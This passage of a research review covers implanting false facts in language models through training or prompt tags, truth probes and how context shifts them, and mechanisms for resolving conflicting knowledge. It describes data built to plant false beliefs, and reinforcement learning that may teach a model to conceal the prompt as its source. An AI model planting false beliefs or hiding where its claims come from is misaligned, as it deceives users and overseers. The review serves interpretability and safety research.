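| Documents with annotations | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "safety test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Adding the annotations gave no consistent protection. The overall 91% figure seems to combine both versions of Goggles, since the "fictional" version alone averages 88% across the four tests.

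In-context distillation, a simpler method, did at least as well as the "fictional" version where Penman tested it. It trains the model simultaneously on the documents and on answers from a copy of the model that has the "fictional" label in its prompt. But it needs new questions and answers for every claim, whereas the Goggles network can be reused once trained.

Both methods show that an 8-billion-parameter model can store the content of a document together with its status as fiction. Neither shows that a model learns a label by reading it in a training document. With Goggles, the documents have no label, and the person running the training decides which ones to pass through the network. Ordinary training on annotated text seems to lack a signal that makes the model store content and status together.

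The "safety test" version provides some evidence that a model can also store where a claim came from. Among answers that treated the claim as false, 79% of those about the dentist mentioned the safety test, compared with 10% of those about Sheeran. Late in training, no answers to neutral questions mentioned it. The model therefore seems to recall the source mainly when a question concerns whether the content is real.

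These results come from one researcher and one model, and the Goggles figures come from a single trained network for each version. Preparing a network took about 190 processor-hours on high-end chips. Penman also found that the method stops working if later training uses a lower learning rate than the one used to prepare the network, which makes the adjustments at each step smaller.

### False facts given in the prompt

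Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied the reverse problem of getting a single model to treat any false fact in its prompt as its own knowledge, so that researchers wouldn't have to finetune a new model for every claim. They gave Qwen3-8B a false fact inside a special tag and counted an answer as belief only if the model used the fact without naming the prompt as its source.

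The original model rarely met this standard. When it went along with a fact, it nearly always attributed the fact to the prompt. The finetuned models lacked this kind of source tracking. Prompted models did well on Slocum and colleagues' tests of generality partly because those tests did not penalise a model for citing the prompt.

To change this behaviour, Sutradhar and Roger finetuned the model on synthetic documents about many different false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the rate of belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was about 76% for test facts from that generator and about 60% for facts from two public datasets.

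The resulting belief was weaker than when a model was finetuned on documents about a single fact. When a user objected twice and claimed to have checked authoritative sources, the model gave up the fact more often than models finetuned on that fact alone. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so most of its apparent belief came from following the tag.

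Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the finetuned model still represents false claims as false internally. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from a middle layer into the words it makes more likely in the output. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the prompt contained a false claim, but in the finetuned model they appeared about as rarely as with true claims. This suggests that the finetuned model no longer represents the claim as false, although it might still do so in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

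In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt in its answer or written reasoning. Belief rates rose on some tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt.

### Why training might lose a warning

None of these experiments establishes why a warning works in a prompt but not in training, so the explanations are conjecture. The two cases do differ mechanically. A warning in the prompt is part of the input when the model answers, and the weights stay the same. After training, the question comes without the warning, so the warning can affect the answer only through the changes it made to the weights during training.

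Penman suggests that the number of tokens could matter. If a 60-token warning precedes a 500-token document, about 89% of the scored tokens belong to the document, so most of the adjustments make the document's content more probable. The rest make it more probable that a document begins with a warning, which has little effect on how the model later answers a question.

The training data may also not determine when the claim applies. A model could learn to produce the claim only after a warning, or to produce it everywhere. Both behaviours predict the annotated documents equally well, and if no other training text covers the claim, training doesn't penalise producing it everywhere. Slocum and colleagues' results with a marker prefix partly fit this idea. The marker made models less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations, but the models still gave the false answer when asked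 without it. A prefix can therefore affect when a model brings up a claim without limiting where the model treats it as true.

Sutradhar and Roger had more success in tying a claim to its context. Their training included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. When they trained on documents alone, the effect also appeared on prompts with no tag, which suggests that examples from outside the context help a model learn when a claim applies. Belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level at the lowest of three learning rates but rose at the two higher ones. Their tag stated the fact rather than warning against it, so these results may not carry over to warnings.

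Slocum and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the instruction to pretend worked in conversations. They propose that the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes how the model plays that role instead of how it normally answers. A simpler possibility is that a chat model told to pretend already gives most of the required answers, so training has little left to change. Measuring how much the weights change with and without the instruction would help separate these explanations.

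## Probing for truth, and how context shifts it

Slocum and colleagues used truth probes to test whether a model treats an implanted claim like real knowledge. What the test shows depends on whether the probe responds to a claim's truth, as far as the training text supports it, or only to its fit with the current conversation. The difference matters most for claims on which sources disagree. If the probe responds only to fit, it can classify the same claim as true in one prompt and false in another.

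### How to build a truth probe

Most truth probes follow the same recipe:

1. Write statements that anyone can check, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France" and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador", and label each one true or false.
2. Give each statement to the model and record the hidden state at one layer, usually for the last token.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the labels from the hidden states.
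4. Test the classifier on statements about a different subject, such as medicines.

The last step guards against a probe that has only learned something about cities.

The classifier computes a score w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights that defines the truth direction, and b is a constant. Logistic regression finds w by repeated adjustment. The simpler mass-mean method sets w to the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones.

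Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The truth direction is then (2, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the probe's score. A new hidden state of (2.5, 4) differs from the midpoint of the averages by (0.5, 3). Its score is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1. The logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, gives 0.73, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

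A probe's score mainly reflects distance from a decision boundary, not degree of belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe works badly. The labels are also a problem because people assign them using facts the model may not have learned. If a model never encountered the city of Bissau in training, researchers would still label "Bissau is in Congo" false, although the model has no basis for judging it.

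### First results and an objection

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, summarise the early work. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found truth directions without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes an affirmed version x⁺ and a denied version x⁻ of each claim, and looks for a probe whose outputs p for the two add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet this condition, so the method also penalises indecision. The penalty for each pair is

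[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 receive a penalty of 0.01, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 receive a penalty of 0.25. These probes often did better than asking the model directly. But swapping the two outputs doesn't change the penalty, so the method can find an axis without determining which end is "true".

Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that probes fitted to one dataset of simple, uncontroversial statements worked well on their other datasets. They then shifted hidden states along the probes' directions. The mass-mean direction had the largest effect on how likely the model was to call a false statement true.

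Levinstein and Herrmann objected in the same year that such a probe may track something that only correlates with truth. In most text, true claims are also widely believed, so a probe that detects commonly made claims would pass the usual tests. They also repeated some of the earlier experiments and found that the probes failed on negated statements, even when their training data included them. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any probe found by Contrast-Consistent Search, there is an arbitrary probe with the same penalty. In their experiments, methods that used no labels failed when truth was not the most prominent feature of the text.

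Common belief differs from truth only where a corpus contains popular mistakes. Training a probe on capital cities can't reveal whether it tracks truth or common belief, because nearly everyone who writes about capitals gets them right.

Later work answered part of the objection. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, report that Bürger and colleagues addressed the failure on negated statements by using a two-dimensional space instead of a single direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds consistent truth directions only in more capable models, so some early failures may have come from weak models. It also warns that truth probes may measure something other than truth.

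Researchers still disagree about how far probes transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that probes carry over between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail between very different ones. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues tested two open models and partly confirmed the earlier results, but found it hard to extend them to statements written by a language model. This difficulty is important because hand-made statements about cities are unlike most text in which a false claim would matter.

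### What the preceding sentences do to a claim

Schouten and colleagues tested how a probe's output for a claim changes when related sentences precede the claim. They used Llama 2 7B and 13B, and two versions of OLMo 7B, one only pretrained and one finetuned to follow instructions.

One dataset consists of school science questions. A typical prompt has a question, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and two possible answers, December and June. These are followed by premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, each marked correct or incorrect. The prompt ends with one proposed answer, and the probe estimates the probability that it is right. The other dataset describes pictures that the model cannot see, so the truth of a claim depends entirely on the description.

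The probes responded to the premises. The clearest comparison keeps the proposed answer the same and changes only whether the prompt marks the premises as correct. These are average probabilities from a logistic-regression probe on Llama 2 7B, which Schouten and colleagues had fitted to questions without any premises:

| Relation of premises to the answer | Premises marked correct | Premises marked incorrect |
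|---|---|---|
| Support it | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Contradict it | 0.24 | 0.41 |

These shifts go the right way even though the probe was trained on isolated claims, without premises. The direction it found is therefore sensitive to context.

But irrelevant text also changed the probe's probability. When the researchers replaced the premises with random characters, the probability changed about as much as it did with the real premises, counting changes in either direction. Unrelated sentences had about 0.9 times the effect of the real premises. Fitting the probe to questions with premises reduced both effects to a little over half. Some of the apparent response to evidence may therefore be a response to the presence of any extra text.

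When a prompt marks a premise as incorrect, a model could sensibly either accept the marking and reason from the premise's denial, or ignore the marking and rely on its own assessment of the premise. If it ignored the marking, the probability of the answer would be the same whichever way the prompt marked the premise. The probabilities above are closer to what we would expect if the model accepted the marking. In OLMo, the later layers depended much more on the marking in the instruction-tuned version than in the pretrained version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they contradict its own assessment.

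To test for a causal effect, they altered the hidden states for the premises in Llama 2 13B without changing the prompt, moving premises that the prompt marked as correct towards the false side. The probability of answers supported by the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted answers rose. This is evidence that a premise's position along the direction helps determine the positions of later claims. However, they measured the effect with the same direction they had used to make the change, and did not check whether the model's own answers changed.

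Adarsh and colleagues studied newer models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and measured how far context rotates the truth direction. They told the model to support or refute each statement, with and without a relevant passage. They defined the truth vector as the hidden state before the true reply minus the hidden state before the false reply. The vectors with and without the passage were nearly at right angles in early layers and more similar in middle layers, but never fully aligned. Passages that conflicted with the model's parametric memory rotated the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

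This measure has a weakness. Swapping a statement's "true" and "false" labels would reverse both of its vectors without changing the angle between them. The angle could therefore reflect how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, whether or not the statement is true. The conflicting passages were also longer on average, at 82 words compared with 51.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

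A probe with two outcomes, true and false, has to place every statement somewhere between them, even statements about places that don't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third outcome, "neither". To train and test the probe, they generated names for cities, medicines and everyday words that appear neither in the real world nor in known fiction. They used statements containing these names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", alongside true and false ones in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

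This method looks for the most informative tokens in the final part of a sentence, where the claim becomes true or false, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The standard recipe instead assumes that the last token carries all the relevant information. The method trains separate classifiers for true, false and neither, then combines their scores into three probabilities.

For comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let three ordinary true/false probes abstain when their scores did not clearly favour one label. These probes still often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence, and they transferred poorly to new subjects. The three-way probe did better on both counts, so hidden states contain a signal that distinguishes unfamiliar claims from false ones.

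Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites. Their effective rank, which would be 1 if both lay on one line and 2 if they were fully independent, was 1.93. The design may explain part of this, because each classifier also has to separate its class from the invented statements. The two directions therefore need not be exact opposites even if true and false statements lie at the two ends of a line.

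To test causation, the researchers shifted hidden states along each direction just before the model completed a statement. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.439 for the three-way probe's "true" direction and 0.155 for the mass-mean direction. But a version of Bürger and colleagues' probe, which transferred poorly, reached 0.411. A direction can therefore influence a model's output without reliably indicating truth on new subjects.

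A three-way probe can put disputed claims in the same "neither" class as claims the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a claim as "neither" when the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the claim and its denial. A claim about an invented city meets this definition because the training text has nothing on the city. A claim that half the sources assert and half deny can also meet it, if support for each side falls below the threshold. The researchers tested only invented names, and note that their results may not carry over to ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

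### Familiar fiction and invented places

A model may have read a lot about Bikini Bottom, the undersea home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, but nothing about a randomly generated town. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference affects how models classify ordinary true statements. They used 21 open models and the same three subjects (cities, medicines and word meanings), and added statements from well-known fiction.

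They first confirmed that the fictional statements were more familiar to the models than the invented ones. On average, the models gave the key words in fictional statements a higher probability than those in invented statements, but a lower probability than those in true or false statements about the real world. The hidden states for fictional statements were also about as close together as those for invented ones, or closer.

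Dies and colleagues then retrained the three-way probe, labelling all the fictional statements "true" in one condition and a set of invented statements "true" in another. They counted the factually true statements that the probe had classified as true before retraining but no longer did. These losses stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Invented statements often caused at least as many losses as fictional ones, but which type caused more varied, and the differences were small.

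The boundary between true and untrue statements is therefore fairly stable. But the experiment changed only the probe, not the model's hidden states. For cities, the dataset also has 700 fictional statements and 1,752 in one of the invented sets, so relabelling the invented ones could move the boundary further just because there are more of them.

A second experiment changed the prompt instead. The researchers placed 100 fictional or invented statements before a true statement and asked the model whether the statement was true, false or neither. These are the median percentages of statements that a model had called true without the extra text but no longer called true with it:

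| Text before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Only statements true within their fiction | 17% | 29% |
| Invented statements resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented statements resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |

Here "resembling" refers to letter patterns, which the researchers matched so that odd spelling alone would not explain the difference.

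These shifts are far larger than those in the probe experiment, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The probe experiment tested each statement on its own, so it could not measure the effect of putting 100 statements about nonexistent places before it. The prompt experiment doesn't show whether the hidden states changed or only the model's choice of answer did. It also counts "neither" as a loss, though "neither" is a natural guess for the next item after 100 such statements.

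With help from another language model, Dies and colleagues looked for themes among the statements that lost their status and found that many involved missing context. "Lima is in the United States" is true of a city in Ohio but false of the capital of Peru. Other cases included places with a disputed political status and medicines that treat only some forms of a disease. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but it suggests that a claim is more likely to lose its status when its truth depends on a condition the sentence leaves out.

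### Replaying a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, measured hidden states after realistic dialogue, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the factual answer, and presented each question once with each answer. They recorded the hidden state as the model processed the word "Yes" or "No", so they could compare both answers regardless of which one the model would have given.

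For each set of questions, they computed a margin:

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

The score comes from a logistic regression fitted to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A positive margin means that factual answers score as more "factual" than non-factual ones, and a negative margin means the reverse.

The control was a short prompt in which the user declares it "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, followed by two examples. With a probe fitted to questions that had no earlier text, the margin for general facts turned negative within a few turns. The facts stored in the model's weights had not changed, so this probe had evidently captured something closer to "the answer that is right to give here" than to factual truth. For a chat model in ordinary use, the two nearly always coincide.

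Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why more data of the same kind can't solve this problem. If the true answer and the expected answer are the same in every training example, the examples cannot determine which one the probe measures. If the two later differ, the probe may give the wrong answer even though the hidden state still encodes the true one. Including training examples in which the two answers differ solves the problem.

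In their remaining experiments, Lampinen and colleagues added questions asked on "opposite day" to the probe's training set, with answers labelled by whether they were factually true. The probe then had to use a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers whether or not the user has asked for reversed ones.

Even this direction did not stay fixed over a conversation. The researchers replayed two existing dialogues to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. General facts stayed roughly in place, but factual and non-factual answers about each conversation's topic switched sides.

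The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern. These are the percentages of factual answers:

| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness dialogue | After chakras dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

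Gemma had not written these dialogues, but its hidden states shifted in much the same way when the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with it.

In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma's hidden states for questions on this topic moved back and forth as it took each side in turn. Ending the chakras dialogue with an exchange in which the chatbot criticises its earlier replies also moved the answers on that topic partway back.

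Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. When Gemma's side of the dialogue contained a science-fiction story the user had requested, about a civilisation inside the sun, its hidden states for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model that gains consciousness changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to stories being explicitly pretence. Length could also contribute, since each story is a single reply while the conversations run over several turns. With only two stories, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

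The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and barely present in the 4-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the "opposite day" result. With no earlier text, that model answered 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, which is close to guessing, so the researchers had no stable baseline for measuring a change.

### Truth in the world or truth for a speaker

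These experiments allow two interpretations of a truth direction. It may represent whether a claim is true in the world, according to what the model learned in training, or whether the claim is true according to the current speaker or context. The second interpretation fits both the mixture account of pretraining and the truthful and untruthful personas that Joshi and colleagues proposed.

Transfer from statements about cities to statements about medicines supports both readings equally, because without other cues the model usually predicts an ordinary informed writer, who says true things about both subjects. The response to premises in Schouten and colleagues' experiment is also compatible with both readings, since anyone seeking the truth should consider evidence. The effect of random characters supports neither reading and suggests that the directions also pick up features unrelated to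 truth.

Lampinen and colleagues' conversations are harder to explain under the first reading. A few turns of unsupported talk could conceivably change the model's assessment of the facts about chakras, but in the two-sided argument that assessment would have to reverse every time the speaker changed. A direction that follows the current speaker would reverse automatically. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation.

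Both readings predict that general facts stay stable, so this stability doesn't favour the first. A person who believes in chakras still expects sound not to travel through a vacuum. The weak effect of stories also fits the second reading, because someone who has just told a story on request goes back to speaking as themselves. The second reading doesn't explain why the recovery is only partial when the chatbot criticises its earlier replies. Traces of the earlier role may remain in the context, or the critic may be a less definite character.

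The two readings can both be true, because hidden states have room for more than one direction. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues that used short stories in which a character may be mistaken. Linear probes could recover both what the character believes and what is true in the story. Representing both is more useful for contradictory claims, because it separates the claim, who holds it and whether it is accurate. Probes of this kind do not show how a network stores rival answers to one question.

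Lampinen and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that the factual answer disappears from the hidden states during role-play. They trained their probe on general questions, with and without the "opposite day" prompt. None of the training examples came from a character who sincerely holds a false view, so the probe wasn't trained to distinguish the facts from such a character's opinions. A stricter test would be to train a probe on many role-play conversations, with the disputed claims always labeled by whether they are factually true, and then apply it to a new conversation with a different character.

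Jayabahu ran a simpler version of this test, using a game in which the model has to report a secret value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on both situations recovered the true value perfectly from a model that always lied to the rival. But the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may only have read a copy of it, whereas claims about chakras or vaccines have to come from the model's weights. In the variant where the model had to infer the value, none of the models lied reliably enough to repeat the test.

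## Locating competing answers inside the network

Researchers use the logit lens and activation patching to find where in a network two competing answers to a question appear and which parts determine the answer the model gives. They often study models that they have trained on contradictory facts.

### The logit lens and activation patching

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the hidden state it receives. The model normally converts the hidden state into next-token probabilities only after the final layer. The logit lens does this conversion after an earlier layer, showing which answer the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing.

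Suppose a model has learned from one biography that the fictional Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm, and from another that he studied at the University of Ohfgrgr. After a prompt ending in "University of", the next token should be "Uk" or "Oh". Let the hidden state at a middle layer be (2, 1), using invented scores for "Uk" and "Oh" in that order. The probability of "Uk" is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. If the next layer adds (0, 1.5), the state becomes (2, 2.5), and "Oh" leads with a probability of 0.62.

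Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about someone who attended only Ukopnwm and saves one layer's output at the last token. The researcher then runs the prompt about Niels, replaces that layer's output at the last token with the saved one, and lets the later layers recompute. If the probability of "Uk" rises from 0.38 to 0.70, the patch has an effect of 0.32 and changes the answer to "Uk".

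The result depends on which prompts the researcher chooses, how large a part they replace, and how they measure success. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) takes this caution from earlier work. In this example, the copied output may also contain details about the other person.

### Two biographies for one person

The example of Niels Cavalli comes from *Where Knowledge Collides*, in which researchers trained four models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, a second biography gave a different university or employer. The university and company names were random strings, so the models could not have learned them in pretraining. Training ran through the biographies 40 times for GPT-2 XL and 20 times for Qwen3-4B.

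Afterwards, each model gave the second biography's answer for about half of the 1,000 people (between 486 and 503), as expected if neither biography had an advantage.

The researchers also trained a clean copy of each model without the second biographies, and compared the two copies using the logit lens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the uncertainty of the prediction fell by similar amounts in both copies until layer 40. After that, it kept falling in the clean copy but rose in the copy with conflicts. The other three models followed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that a model's prediction forms early and that conflicting knowledge affects it only in the final layers. But low uncertainty in a middle layer shows only that the logit lens gives most of the probability to a few tokens, which need not include either university.

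The researchers copied activations from the clean model into the conflicted one while both processed the same prompt, so that patching would not bring in another person's details. They patched either a whole attention layer or selected attention heads. An attention layer in these models has 25 to 32 heads, and each head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds it to the current hidden state. For each question, the researchers selected the 30 heads across the network that contributed most to the model's answer.

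They repeated the experiment with real facts, for which they wrote the contradicting texts by substituting a false answer. These are the percentages of answers that flipped from the second text's claim to the first's:

| Model | Best single layer, invented people | Best single layer, real facts | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
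| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The best layer was always close to the end, such as layer 14 of 16 in Llama. This is partly a consequence of the method, because a patch near the end leaves few later layers that could restore the original answer. The researchers also patched only attention, although earlier work suggests that the feed-forward (MLP) layers, the other main component of a transformer, help recall facts.

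Real facts were harder to flip in every model. The researchers suggest this is because they could not control how often each answer had appeared in pretraining. Results on invented people may therefore overstate how neatly models separate conflicting claims learned from ordinary text.

The researchers also looked for a general mechanism for resolving conflicts by identifying heads that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the people. Patching only these heads flipped between 5% and 52% of the answers about invented people and between 3% and 29% of those about real facts. The researchers take this as evidence that separate circuits retrieve each answer and the stronger signal determines the output. However, the test is weak for GPT-2 XL because it patched only five of that model's 1,200 heads.

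### Do heads specialise in memory or context?

In 2024, Jin and colleagues studied prompts that contradict a model's memory. They proposed that some attention heads, called memory heads, promote only the remembered answer, while others, called context heads, promote only the answer in the prompt. Removing the context heads should then make a model rely on its memory.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) dispute this division. They asked a Gemma model for the capitals of countries after giving it either a single sentence naming the wrong capital or a coherent paragraph supporting the wrong answer. They then set the output of one head at a time to zero.

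With the single sentence, removing any one of four heads increased the probability of the prompt's answer by 11 to 18 percentage points, more than removing any other head did. With the paragraph, removing one of these four reduced that probability by 17 points and removing another reduced it by 13, and the remembered answer became more probable. The same head can therefore promote the remembered answer with one prompt and the prompt's answer with another.

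Some of this reversal could be simple damage, since breaking almost any part of the network may lower the probability of the prompt's answer when the paragraph has already made it very likely. But Li and colleagues also found that removals interact. With the paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. If each head had a fixed role, removing the other seven should have raised the probability further.

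They propose instead that influential heads hold both kinds of information in superposition, meaning that the same weights encode both. A head's contribution depends on the hidden states it receives from earlier layers.

They illustrate this with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer and learns two tasks. One task is to recall a fact about a subject. The other is to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The second head handles both tasks. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the copied answer if

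exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

and the remembered answer if the right side is larger. C₁ and C₂ are how strongly the head attends to the token to copy and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it then promotes each answer. If C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 5.4, so the model copies from the prompt.

The first head gives the second the information it needs for copying. If a researcher removes only the first head, the second stops copying and recalls the fact instead. If the researcher removes both because both looked like context heads, the model also loses its memory of the fact. Li and colleagues prove that training can produce a head that both copies and recalls, but only under strong simplifying assumptions, including that the first layer has already learned its part perfectly.

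### When a conflict between documents becomes readable

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish prompts containing conflicting documents from versions of the same prompts with the conflict removed.

For most types of conflict, the probe's score rose above 0.85 in the middle to late layers (chance is 0.5). There was no single layer at which conflicts in general became readable:

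- Conflicts over dates, and between people who share a name, reached a high score earliest.
- Misinformation, and conflicts that emerge only through reasoning, became readable later.
- Differences of perspective were most readable in the middle layers, and less so towards the end.
- Where sources differed only in how specific they were, the score was high in early layers, dipped, and rose again.

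GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with a different design, showed similar trends.

The researchers usually removed a conflict by deleting the evidence on one side, so the versions without conflict tend to be shorter. A probe could partly be detecting length or the number of documents. Those differences can't explain every result, because the probe stayed near chance on news articles that disagreed through emphasis and choice of facts, even though the researchers had deleted articles there too. When sources contradicted each other openly, the probe scored high across the layers. It seems to detect explicit disagreement much better than disagreement that a reader has to infer.

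*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also reports a readable signal, with hidden states forming two separable clusters, one for statements that agree with the model's knowledge and one for statements that conflict with it. This signal may differ from a general sign that the model is about to make a mistake. In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier trained to detect false answers from Falcon-7B's outputs detected knowledge conflicts with only 51.9% accuracy, though it reached only 62.6% on its original task.

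### The first document has the most influence

The same researchers measured how much each document contributed to a model's summary. They used Shapley values, which average how much more probable the summary becomes when a document joins each possible combination of the others. A separate small model calculated the probabilities. These are the first document's shares, with the approximate share it would have if all documents counted equally:

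| Type of conflict | Equal share | Llama-3.1-8B, original order | Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | GPT-OSS-20B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who share a name | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% | 55.2% |
| Level of detail | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% | 27.4% |
| Perspective | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 46.5% |

The first document still dominated after shuffling, so its position matters, not only its content. The bias also appeared in the hidden states at every layer of both models, where the state for all the documents together was closer in direction to the state for the first document alone than to the states for the others.

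To reduce the bias, the researchers shifted the hidden states towards the average of the states for the individual documents. Llama's accuracy on questions with conflicting dates rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, but GPT-OSS-20B's rose only from 63.2% to 64.1%. A different method, which strengthens the influence of the whole context without balancing the documents, raised Llama's accuracy to 34.7%. Most of Llama's gain may therefore come from strengthening the documents' influence in general.

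### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

A conflict can be detectable in the hidden states without affecting the answer. Conflicts over dates were among the earliest to become detectable in Llama-3.1-8B, but without the intervention the model answered fewer than a fifth of these questions correctly. Larger models did better but still made many errors. GPT-5, from August 2025, correctly answered 68.0% of the questions about dates, 61.5% of those involving misinformation, and 43.6% of those that required reasoning across conflicting statements.

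Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, studied the same gap in newer models' written replies. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions that all five could answer correctly without help. Each question came with a document supporting a wrong answer. Only about a third of the replies pointed out the conflict.

For Gemini and two open models, the conflict appeared noticeably more often in the written reasoning than in the explanation for the user. In every model, replies that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. But some replies, mostly from Gemini and Qwen, flagged the conflict and still adopted the document's wrong answer. Luo and colleagues call this flagged adoption, and they call it silent adoption when the reply adopts the document's answer without mentioning a problem. They did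 not examine hidden states, so the conflict may still have been detectable there in cases of silent adoption.

### Evidence that both answers survive

Researchers can often recover an answer that a model would not otherwise give, which should be hard if training had merged the contradictory claims into one averaged memory. Li and colleagues used four examples about capitals to select attention heads that consistently made the remembered answer more likely. They ran the model once to save these heads' outputs, then ran it again with scaled copies of the outputs added.

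Gemma gave the remembered answer to only 0.2% of questions, averaged over six kinds of fact, when the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph. The intervention raised this to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% it reached with no false context. Changing the heads in a single run raised it to only 52.7%, which fits the finding that changes to several heads interfere with one another. Because the examples covered only capitals, the recovered names of authors and company founders must have come from the model's own weights.

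In *Where Knowledge Collides*, a similar intervention on conflicts within memory produced the other answer for 84% to 99% of the invented people and 48% to 78% of the real facts.

The evidence therefore suggests that the network retains two answers rather than a single blended one, but the two rely on many of the same heads. When the researchers discarded heads that contributed strongly to both answers, only 5 to 14 of the top 30 remained on average.

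The evidence that the choice between answers happens in later layers is weaker. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that, in logit-lens readings of 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Earlier work found that undisputed factual answers also form in later layers, so the late separation may only reflect where answers become readable. The logit lens would also miss an earlier choice stored in a form it can't read.

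Most of the interventions used models with at most 8 billion parameters and questions about a single fact. Small models may not have learned the fact at all. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, so when they repeat a false author from the prompt, there may be no memorised answer competing with it. Results also depend on the prompt's wording. Given the same false capital, Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised answer in 0% of cases when the prompt asked a plain question, but in 95% when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of". A head's apparent role in one template may therefore not carry over to another.

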